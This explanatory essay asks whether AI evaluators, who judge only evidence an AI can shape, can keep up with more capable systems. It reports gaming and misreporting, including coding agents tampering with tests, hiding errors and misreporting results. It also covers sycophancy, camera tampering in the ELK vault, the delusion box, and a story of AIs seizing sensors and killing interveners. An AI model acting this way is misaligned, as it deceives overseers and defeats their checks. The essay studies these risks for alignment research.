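# When AI Evaluators See Only Evidence That the AI Can Shape

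## What an evaluator sees and what is being judged

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely by judging their work. An evaluator, which can be a person, another model or a program, scores the system's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. People also rely on evaluators when deciding whether to put a finished system into use or accept a given piece of its work. In most practical tasks, the evaluator sees only evidence of the result, such as camera images, test results, logs, sensor readings or the system's own account of what it did.

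Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, relies heavily on evaluators' judgments. Researchers disagree about whether those judgments will stay good enough as systems grow more capable. Some argue that judging work is easier than doing it, so evaluators can keep supervising systems that outperform them. Others object that evaluators judge evidence rather than outcomes, and that a capable system can learn to produce favorable evidence without a good outcome.

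### From a repair to a reward

Program repair is a convenient example for this argument because nearly every step leaves a record and developers now train coding agents on it at large scale. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models build repair tasks. They start from a pull request, which is a set of changes that a programmer proposed to a software project, and the attached issue, which describes what was wrong. They separate the repair from the tests that came with it, return the project to its broken state, and place it in an isolated environment with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must return fail for the broken project and pass for the repaired one. The agent in training gets the issue and the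 broken project, and must write a patch, which is a set of edits that fixes the problem.

The agent acts by opening files, running commands and changing code. The outcome is what actually happens as a result, whether or not anyone sees it. Here, the outcome is whether the program now behaves as its users wanted. Nobody can try every input the program might receive, so the script tries some. The results are the observation, the part of the situation that reaches the evaluator. The evaluator (in this case the script) turns the observation into a judgment, and the judgment becomes a reward, a single number. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses about the simplest reward possible for bug repair, which is +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.

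Training then adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a function from the state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. For a coding agent, the policy is the language model, and the actions are the text and commands it produces. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

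The outcome has no separate entry into that update. Write $s$ for the outcome, $o$ for the observation and $J$ for the evaluator's judgment. The reward is

$$r = J(o),$$

and $s$ matters only so far as it changes $o$. Suppose one patch repairs the program, while another recognises the particular inputs in the tests and returns the expected answers for those alone. If both produce the same test results, both earn +1, and the algorithm has no information with which to favour the real repair. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, which Lambert describes as a guard against over-optimization. It limits how far the policy can drift, but it carries no information about the outcome either.

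When people judge the work, training adds steps between their judgment and the reward, because asking a person about every attempt is impractical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the policy using the reward model's scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether the work is correct, what people with limited time conclude about it, and what score the reward model gives it. Only the score directly affects the policy. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and program repair, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although passing the tests does not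 guarantee that a patch is correct.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a partial measure of how much that matters in practice. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. That estimate is adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted. Some rejections concerned style rather than whether the bug was fixed, but others were for patches that broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem in the issue. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the figure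 is weak evidence of what current agents could do with feedback. The study does show that patches can fairly often pass the tests without being working repairs, even when nobody is trying to bring that about.

### Where the evidence can be shaped

An agent that tries to get a more favorable judgment, or that training has pushed toward getting one, can do so at several points in the chain without improving the program. Faking is making an outcome look achieved, by any of these means, without achieving it.

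An agent can choose what to leave in the log that a reviewer reads. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF learns when people see only part of the situation. It uses the example of an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages to a place where the operating system discards them. A repair agent can do the same with the output of a failing command. Every line in the resulting log may be true, but the reviewer doesn't see the line that mattered.

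An AI can interfere with the measuring device. In program repair, the tests are files, often in the same project the agent is editing, so the agent can rewrite a failing test until it passes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate measurement tampering, in which a system subverts the measurements of an outcome so that the outcome appears good. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes restoring the original tests before grading, because an agent might otherwise pass by editing them. In the training runs that the Qwen Team reviewed, 3.69% of attempts involved tampering with the tests and 8.25% involved tampering with the surrounding test machinery. In an environment the team had already hardened, these attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall.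 The lower pass rates are somewhat reassuring, but agents may tamper more on bugs they would have failed to fix anyway, in which case the comparison understates how much tampering helps them.

The agent can also shape the evidence through its own report. A coding agent usually ends with a message on what it found, changed and checked, and a busy reviewer may read little else. The message can state that the full set of tests passes when the agent ran only one. Tests that the agent writes for its own patch raise a similar problem, because they are in effect its claim about what the patch ought to do. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that when one run of an agent produces both the patch and the test, the errors in the two can agree and create false confidence. It proposes having a separate agent write the tests and then freezing them, but this helps only if the tests are good. With the same repairing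 agent, feedback from a weak test-writer lowered the share of resolved issues from 61.2% to 57.3%, while feedback from a much stronger one raised it to 65.3%.

Last, an agent can influence the evaluator's beliefs. To draw a conclusion from an observation, an evaluator has to assume something about what the observation usually means. In the installation example, a log without errors could mean that the installation succeeded, that the agent never attempted it, or that the agent hid a failure, and an optimistic user rewards all three alike. Code reviewers also use rules of thumb. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, their programming model made fewer of the common errors that people check for, and that some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators thought to write. A repair agent whose patch avoids common errors can get faulty logic past a reviewer who takes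 their absence as a sign of care. The reviewer then draws the wrong conclusion even though the log is complete and the tests are untouched.

These routes are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may do nothing about the others. Restoring the original tests reverses an agent's edits to them but has no effect on a misleading closing message. Reading the whole log helps against selective quotation, but much less against code written to look right, whether by design or by selection.

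### Error, selected appearance and deception

A wrong patch that earns a reward can have quite different histories, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Sometimes an evaluator accepts bad work by mistake, because the tests covered too little or the reviewer was tired, and not because the agent's behaviour had adapted to that weakness. Evaluators can also reject good work by mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and not to accept every valid solution. Such errors make rewards noisy, and they would occur even if no agent could adapt to its evaluator.

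A policy may also drift into looking good because looking good earned the reward. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including work that the evaluator overrates, so the evaluator's mistakes are no longer accidents. For example, in April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's explanation involves reward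 signals and their relative weights, and doesn't require the model to have had any plan.

Program repair shows the same drift. The Qwen Team trained one version of a model on test results alone and another with a monitor that watched the agent's commands and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Without the monitor, the pass rate could rise during training even as a growing share of passes came from shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the unmonitored model passed with a flagged shortcut in 28.57% of attempts and without one in 40.22%. For the monitored model, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. An agent that copies the original fix has probably repaired the program, so not all of the illegitimate passes were fakes.

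Wen and colleagues tested for the human version of this drift, but their results are in dispute. They rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each programming problem, as a stand-in for the light checks that people perform, and then gave computing students ten minutes to assess each program. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code gave the model only part of the text for about a third of the programming problems. They also report that in a companion experiment on questions about long stories, neither the model nor the reward model received enough of the story to determine the answer. When they repaired one version of the story experiment and used a newer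 model, training raised accuracy to above 70% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the study with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

Deception on purpose is a stronger claim. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, which a blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You* quotes, describes it as "knowingly providing incorrect information to a user", or leaving out crucial information in a way that could create a false belief. In the repair task this would be an agent that has established that the bug is still there and reports it fixed so that the reviewer will accept the patch. A false report alone cannot establish that. One would need evidence that the system had the correct information and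 that the false report served some end. (The word "unintended" in the work of Wen and colleagues is about something else: the developers did not intend the model to mislead.)

The objection that evaluators judge only evidence assumes no more than a drift in training toward behavior that produces favorable evidence. Suppose that on difficult bugs an agent finds a real repair in one attempt out of ten, while writing code that merely satisfies the tests works in five out of ten. Writing to the tests is then rewarded five times as often, so training will tend to strengthen it, whether or not the model represents a reviewer or the false belief a reviewer might form. A moth's wings come to resemble bark in much the same way. The objection holds even if no agent ever deceives deliberately, though one that did would be more dangerous, because it could adapt to a new check before any training had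 rewarded it for doing so.

Fallible evaluators alone are not enough to cause the problem. In the example, the result also depends on the two rates. If real repairs passed the tests more reliably, the same training on the same partial evidence would favour them, and the gap between what the evaluator observes and the actual outcome would do little harm.

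## The case that judging outcomes is easier than producing them

People can usually judge whether something went well more easily than they can make it go well. Those who expect evaluators to keep up with more capable AI systems rely on this difference. In May 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge developed it into a general argument. He began with a remark in a paper on RLHF that a reward model usually generalises better than the policy it scores, meaning that it keeps working further from its training data. Many people who fear catastrophe from AI assume roughly the opposite, that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. Millidge thought they were probably wrong, because he saw alignment as largely dependent on the ability to judge outcomes, which is easier than producing them.

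### Millidge's arguments

Developers often build a reward model by attaching a small network, or even a single linear layer, to a large language model, and they put far less work into it than into the policy. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from text, and Millidge considers their ethical judgments not obviously worse than people's. This is decent evidence that a model can learn what people approve of, although the small layer relies on everything the large model has already learned. But the reward model learns people's judgments, including their blind spots. If reviewers approved patches because the logs were clean, an accurate reward model will approve patches with clean logs.

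It helps to split the judgment in two. The evaluator estimates the outcome from the observation, and then puts a value on that estimate:

$$J(o) = V(\hat{s}(o)).$$

Here $\hat{s}(o)$ is the estimated outcome and $V$ is the value the evaluator places on it. The ease of training reward models suggests that $V$ is easy to learn, but it is little evidence of whether $\hat{s}(o)$ is close to the real outcome $s$. Millidge writes that it is relatively easy to understand whether a hypothetical situation would be good. In a hypothetical situation the facts are given, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the outcome.

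Millidge also appeals to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. The usual formal setting is NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure $C$ such that the answer for an input $x$ is yes exactly when some reasonably short certificate $w$ gives $C(x,w)=1$. In Sudoku, $x$ is the puzzle and $w$ is a completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even though checking a certificate is always fast.

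The checker in this setting has complete access to the puzzle and the grid. No certificate can make it accept when the true answer is no, and that guarantee matters more here than the checker's speed. A grid that satisfies the rules is a solution, regardless of who filled it in or why.

That guarantee comes from the definition of NP and does not extend to problems in general. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from thinking about NP problems. Outside NP, producing a solution can be easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP. His example is choosing the refrigerator that would best serve his long-term values, for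 which he could not write down a formal test. One commenter replied that this is a different difficulty, because choosing a refrigerator is not a formal problem. If so, complexity theory does little to support either side on this example.

Millidge also argues that people rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad situation for a good one. More often, he thinks, they don't know what they want or can't bring it about, and critics greatly outnumber makers. The argument assumes that people generally find out how things went. Wentworth doubts this even for household goods. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it could be in ways he had failed to notice and would have paid to avoid. A commenter reported nearly the opposite, that learning about popular products mostly revealed good design choices. Neither offered data. Any count of human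 failures would also miss bad situations that everyone still took for good ones.

Finally, young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, well before they can do much about it. Millidge takes this as a sign that judgment develops earlier and more robustly than the ability to steer events. But a hungry child has about the best access to an outcome that any evaluator could have. It would be harder for her to tell whether her brother had eaten if she could see only his empty plate.

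### Leike's argument and the exchange over it

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the same principle part of a research plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that people need only a system that is good enough at alignment research and aligned enough to be useful, rather than a permanent solution to alignment. They can then concentrate on evaluating the system's work. He expects evaluating alignment research to be easier than producing it because evaluation is easier than generation in so many other fields. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it.

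Leike's most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Leike reports that when the conference gave the same papers to two committees, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is better than chance, though two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy would be, because both committees see the same manuscript, and an experiment that went wrong without leaving a trace in the text would mislead both.

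The examples differ in how much the evaluator sees. The score of a football match shows who won, and a phone buyer can at least hold the phone. But buyers of nutritional supplements, another of Leike's examples, cannot measure what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor ones. He lists other exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. Inputs designed to mislead can be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know of this trick would miss it. Leike also leaves open how much of evaluation's advantage remains when evaluators can't get feedback from the real world. If running a program might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

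Earlier that year he had set out the plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), and readers argued over whether the principle still holds once an AI is optimised against the evaluator. Wentworth objected that selecting strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He called this a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said recognising a good result is much easier than producing one in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, but less so in fields where everything rests on complicated judgments. He put alignment research somewhere in the middle. He also thought Wentworth was mixing two worries. In his view, whether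 a system finds it easier to hijack its reward signal than to do a hard task has little to do with whether people can assess a research argument.

The second worry poses less of an access problem, because a reader can see the whole of a written argument, though not whether the method it proposes would work. Even so, Wentworth held that evaluation is easy only in fields that already have robust formal definitions of what they study, and that alignment lacks them. Christiano replied that such definitions are themselves easier to recognise than to invent.

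Another commenter put numbers on the objection. Suppose that $2^{200}$ possible texts would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals and that $2^{100}$ of them are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones is right with probability

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}.$$

Finding a correct text takes another 100 bits of selection for truth, which further selection for appearance cannot supply. Longer scrutiny would leave fewer persuasive texts. The commenter guessed that $2^{250}$ would remain after an expert had thought for a day and $2^{150}$ after five years, and correct texts would still be a tiny minority of them.

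Wentworth made a similar counting argument, but Christiano distrusted it because it would apply equally to a person trying to write a convincing proposal. He thought it more informative to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he expected good work to become easier fairly quickly in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes. Wentworth replied that people find it hard to fake a whole train of thought, but an AI that thinks very differently may find it easier to fake human-readable reasoning than to think that way. The exchange ended with Wentworth accepting that a crux was whether evaluation can be no easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect, a claim Christiano thought was obviously wrong.

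Leike conceded part of the objection. Plain RLHF would require unaided people to avoid accepting bad proposals, and he thought it unlikely that they could. He based his hopes on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can write them.

Leike also argues that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. One commenter feared the opposite, that people are too easily convinced, and cited philosophy and cryptography. They guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. Another reply was that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but have seldom been selected for looking safe while being unsafe. That difference seems to me the weak point in Leike's comparison.

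 Experience with human proposals is a poor guide to proposals that training has selected for a reviewer's approval.

### What caution can and cannot protect against

Millidge's remaining argument is that an evaluator can deal with uncertainty cheaply. If she is unsure whether a situation is good, she can assume that it is bad and will generally do fine, whereas a system acting in the world has to explore and take risks. One simple version of such a rule subtracts a penalty for doubt:

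$$J(o) = \mathbb{E}[V(s)\mid o] - \lambda\,\mathrm{SD}[V(s)\mid o].$$

The first term is the value she expects given what she sees, SD is the standard deviation of that value, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious she is.

Suppose that a working repair is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and $\lambda = 1$. One agent submits a log with an unexplained error, and the reviewer gives the repair a 50% chance of working. The expected value and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the reward is 0. Another agent hides the same error. The reviewer sees a clean log and gives the repair a 95% chance of working, so the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the reward is about 0.73. Without the penalty, hiding the error would have raised the reward by only 0.45. The penalty increases the gain from hiding the error because it depends on the reviewer's doubt, which hiding the error reduces.

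A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post made the same distinction for code review. When a reviewer is unsure about some code, she can reject it or ask for an explanation. The greater risk is code she feels sure about because she has overlooked something. The commenter expected this to be rare with a good reviewer and thought that error-tolerant systems could handle the mistakes that got through. That is reasonable for code from ordinary colleagues, but less reassuring for code from a policy trained on the reviewer's approval, because training also reinforces whatever she confidently approves by mistake.

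She can also be cautious about the evidence itself. If she knows that agents sometimes hide errors, a clean log should not raise her confidence to 95%. Honest agents with clean logs then lose reward too, unless she can get better evidence. Leike accepts a similar loss when he discusses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows. He imagines a program that relies on a model's unexplained "intuition" that some number is prime. An AI assistant would point out the lack of evidence, and people would throw the program away even if the number was prime. He thinks alignment research could tolerate losing good work this way. The rule of rejecting unsupported work succeeds in his example because the evidence is visibly missing, but there would be no visible gap if the evidence were faked.

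Millidge, too, concedes that even a reward model that generalises well may have weak points. A policy may find them if it is much more powerful than the reward model and is optimised directly against it without regularisation, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. He adds that such a difference in power is typical of current systems. His concession covers work that the reward model overrates but that people would mark down if they saw it. More human labels might correct those scores, but they would not correct the scores of work that people themselves overrate.

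### Where the advantage holds

More recent versions of the view rely on tasks with good checks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the asymmetry has become one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works in a general sense. His examples include Sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but can be checked quickly by someone else. A completed Sudoku grid shows everything needed to check it, whereas clicking through a website does not reveal whether it stores passwords safely.

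*Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) treats evaluation as one of the main places where Leike's plan could fail, but still gives the plan "a real shot". Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic than before in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His evidence comes mostly from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better in these audits than Sonnet 4.5, from September, which did better than the models released in May. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

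These audits are observations too. A critic of the graphs pointed out that developers keep working to remove the misalignment they can see, so a model will come to look aligned whether or not it is. Leike's team checked for one source of false reassurance, models recognising that they were being tested. The team concluded, partly by inspecting models' internals, that this recognition had some effect, but a small one compared with the measured progress.

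Leike now explicitly ties the argument to people's ability to read and understand what models produce. They still can, and he expects them to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, because it is in their own field. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, he writes, improving them would be more like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at", or raising a score without being able to inspect the test. He also reports little progress during 2025 on supervising hard, fuzzy tasks. A reader added that errors in automated research could go unnoticed because closely related models would make the same ones, leaving no independent group to catch them.

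None of this applies when the observation settles the outcome. Leike's 2022 essay describes a theorem-proving engine whose proofs go to a mechanical checker. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts only proofs that follow from the axioms, so the engine cannot earn a reward with a false proof, no matter how capable it becomes or how training has shaped it. Checking a proof takes little effort, even when finding it may take an enormous amount. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted, but they can do that before the engine starts work.

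## The case that evaluators reward appearances

Few tasks have anything like a proof checker. In most of the rest, an evaluator can approve a result that never happened. Critics of Millidge's and Leike's view expect training to push capable systems toward creating the appearance of results they haven't achieved. Their argument has four premises.

1. Training rewards the evaluator's judgment of the observation. The outcome affects the reward only through the observation.
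2. In most practical tasks, some action sequences make the observation look better to the evaluator without making the outcome better.
3. A stronger search, which covers more action sequences and more complicated ones, finds more of these.
4. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, and has no basis for choosing between two behaviours that score the same.

On this argument, as systems grow stronger, training will favour faking success wherever faking scores higher than real success, and will not remove it where the two score equally.

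The claims about what training rewards and reinforces are hard to dispute because they mostly describe how the method works. The claim that such action sequences exist is false for a theorem prover with a sound checker, but hard to deny for a vault, a factory or a large program. The claim about search needs more care, because a stronger search also finds more ways of really succeeding. The argument therefore requires not just many fakes, but some that score at least as well as the best honest work the system can find.

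### A robot hand and a guarded diamond

One early case actually occurred, in simulation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of RLHF, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watched two short video clips of an agent and picked the one closer to the goal. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 of these judgments and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

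Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

Training had reinforced whatever looked like a grasp from that angle. But the case is poor evidence about stronger search, because the agent was weak by later standards, people noticed the trick, and adding a few lines to the picture stopped it.

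Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a system whose tricks people would not notice. In their example, the SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so they build an AI to do it. A predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video scores best.

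Some plans are simple enough for people to follow. If a weak search proposes covering the lens, they will recognize the trick and mark the plan down. When a plan involves a long, intricate sequence of actions, people can judge only the predicted video. The best-scoring plan might stop the thief, swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera. All of these end with a picture of a diamond on its pedestal, so the search does not favor one over another.

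Unlike the robot, the SmartVault can fail on its first attempt, because its search can select a plan that involves tampering even if tampering has never been rewarded. In the thought experiment, the system also contains the information its evaluators lack. To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent that the camera has been hacked, so Christiano and his co-authors want to train models to report such knowledge.

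The vault also shows how faking could score higher than honest work. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the diamond is visible after an attempted robbery. An honest defence that stops 97% of thieves averages 0.97, while a forged camera feed that fails once in a thousand robberies averages 0.999. Better locks would narrow the gap, but the honest score depends on everything thieves might try, while the forged one depends only on the camera. If both averaged 1, the reward would not favour the locks.

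The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with repeated training in place of a single search. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, the human observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, and training moves the AI toward helping thieves tape up photographs. The AI cooperates because training rewards that more, not because the thief has outwitted it, and it might be able to stop him easily.

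More cameras, set up to watch one another, would be harder to defeat. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors but give two reasons not to rely on them. Sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all, and the researchers would rather not depend on luck to prevent that. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

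### An agent that writes its own inputs

A more attentive evaluator might have caught the robot hand. No amount of attention would help in an older thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), because there the agent controls everything that reaches the judge. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the surroundings produce an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

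$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent itself chooses as part of its action. At the start the program passes observations through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that outputs anything it likes.

Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of idealised agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that honest action earns full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

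$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 gives in by the time it is about 67% sure of the box. This threshold rises to about 91% for an honest reward of 0.9 and approaches 100% as the honest reward approaches 1. That is somewhat reassuring, since an agent that already does well honestly has little to gain by deluding itself. But these thresholds are upper limits, so the agent may well give in sooner.

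An agent that seeks a goal defined on its observations also uses the box once forging the right observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. An agent that tries to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, not theorems, and their agents have unlimited computing power. The paper shows what follows if an agent really does maximise a function of its inputs, but it is not evidence that trained systems do this.

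They also consider an agent whose code the environment can alter. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to preserve its own code. It can already give itself full reward, so the only remaining threat is something that would stop it from doing so. Such an agent could still harm the diamond's owners after losing interest in the diamond.

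An agent is wireheading when it stimulates its own reward signal instead of earning it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends defining the agent's utility on its model of the environment, rather than on its inputs, as a natural way to avoid this. If the agent values a diamond and its model represents the diamond as stolen, a picture of the diamond is worth nothing to it. The model has to be accurate, but inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway, such as when an agent mistakes a dangerous object for a harmless one.

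That seems a good answer to the delusion box as Ring and Orseau describe it. It helps developers less if they train agents by judging what they do, because they first have to make the agent value the diamond rather than a picture of it. If they reward the agent whenever they see a diamond, the reward again depends on what they see.

### A world of good reports

People respond to the fakes they discover. They might take back the reward, punish the fraud and improve the monitoring in the hope of teaching systems to be honest. In 2021 Christiano published a short story about a society that does all of this competently and still loses control.

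AI systems in the story run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and people can no longer follow the details, so they judge by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a strong quarter with no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine. After each failure, people fix the incentives. They impose large penalties for fraud discovered later, replace the false accounts with corrected ones, and use satellites to check on the city.

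The repairs work, and systems learn that a good report this quarter is worth little if it looks suspicious next year. But the penalties apply only when somebody finds out, so a system can avoid them either by doing honest work or by making sure that no evidence of trouble ever reaches anyone. Honest work is probably safer as long as people can investigate independently, but in the story they gradually lose that ability. Machines build the sensors, maintain the communications and audit one another, and some inspectors always find a problem that they cannot explain in terms people would understand. At the end, the machines seize the sensors and data centres and stop or kill anyone who might intervene, while every report remains excellent.

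In the story, unlike the vault, monitoring really improves for years. People would have a long record of frauds caught and corrected, which they could reasonably take as a sign of safety. But the record would look much the same whether the systems had become honest or had learned which frauds people could catch.

Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. He wrote that alignment is somewhat harder in it than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three measures. He also assumed that the systems keep trying to make things look good to people, which is roughly what their training rewarded, and he considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story.

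### Do the stories assume their conclusion?

Tampering goes undetected in these stories largely because their authors say so. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* mentions some trivial remedies for the vault, such as giving the raters a 3D model of the room or hiring a good security expert to protect the camera, and then sets them aside by assumption. Christiano and colleagues explain that they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails in a logically and physically possible situation, "regardless of how likely that is". That rule is sensible for finding weaknesses in a method, but it means the vault example cannot show how likely undetectable tampering is.

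Readers of the 2021 story made a similar point. One asked why some of the inspecting AIs would not earn a lot of reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would train systems to do that. The story therefore requires a plan whose steps do not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out all the catches. He counted this among the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view.

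The argument from the four premises requires much less than the stories assume. It requires only that some fakes get past a particular evaluator, with the time and instruments she has, before she gives the reward. Anyone who could see depth could easily have detected the robot hand's fake, yet it earned reward until someone added the lines. The complaint does refute any attempt to derive a probability from the stories. Experiments are needed to find out how often undetected fakes occur and how quickly their number grows as systems improve.

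### Why a bad check might spoil goals more than skills

A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in August 2026 that flawed training, such as training that rewards some fakes, still tends to make a system more capable but gives it the wrong goals.

One reason is that general ability helps with nearly any task, including tasks the developers set up badly. Beating a good verification system takes intelligence and persistence, and even deceiving a supervisor can teach an AI to think more cleverly. In program repair, an agent that learns to recognise the inputs used in tests gets practice in reading code and guessing what other programmers had in mind. Those abilities carry over to other work, but unfortunately the tendency to write code just to pass the tests may carry over too.

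Models can also correct errors of skill after training in ways that don't work for errors of value. The researcher imagines a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When it later designs a suspension bridge, its calculations contradict one another or its simulation of a storm goes wrong, and it can trace the mistake. Training might instead teach a model to value seeming nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. The model may notice the second desire, but nothing like the failed simulation will show it that the desire is a mistake. Whether it changes depends on what it already values. It could try to become what its trainers intended, but only if they had also succeeded in teaching it to want that.

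Nate Soares had earlier made a similar claim about systems that start to work well far outside their training. He compares capability to a well that many kinds of training lead into, because accurate and useful ways of thinking share a logical structure. He thinks a system can become capable while aiming at almost anything, and he sees no comparable well that would pull its aims toward those of its makers. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, but people became clever enough to invent condoms. He grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee such failures and adjust the training. Soares also expects a sudden jump in capabilities, a view he says he is summarising instead of defending, but the argument about flawed checks doesn't depend on it.

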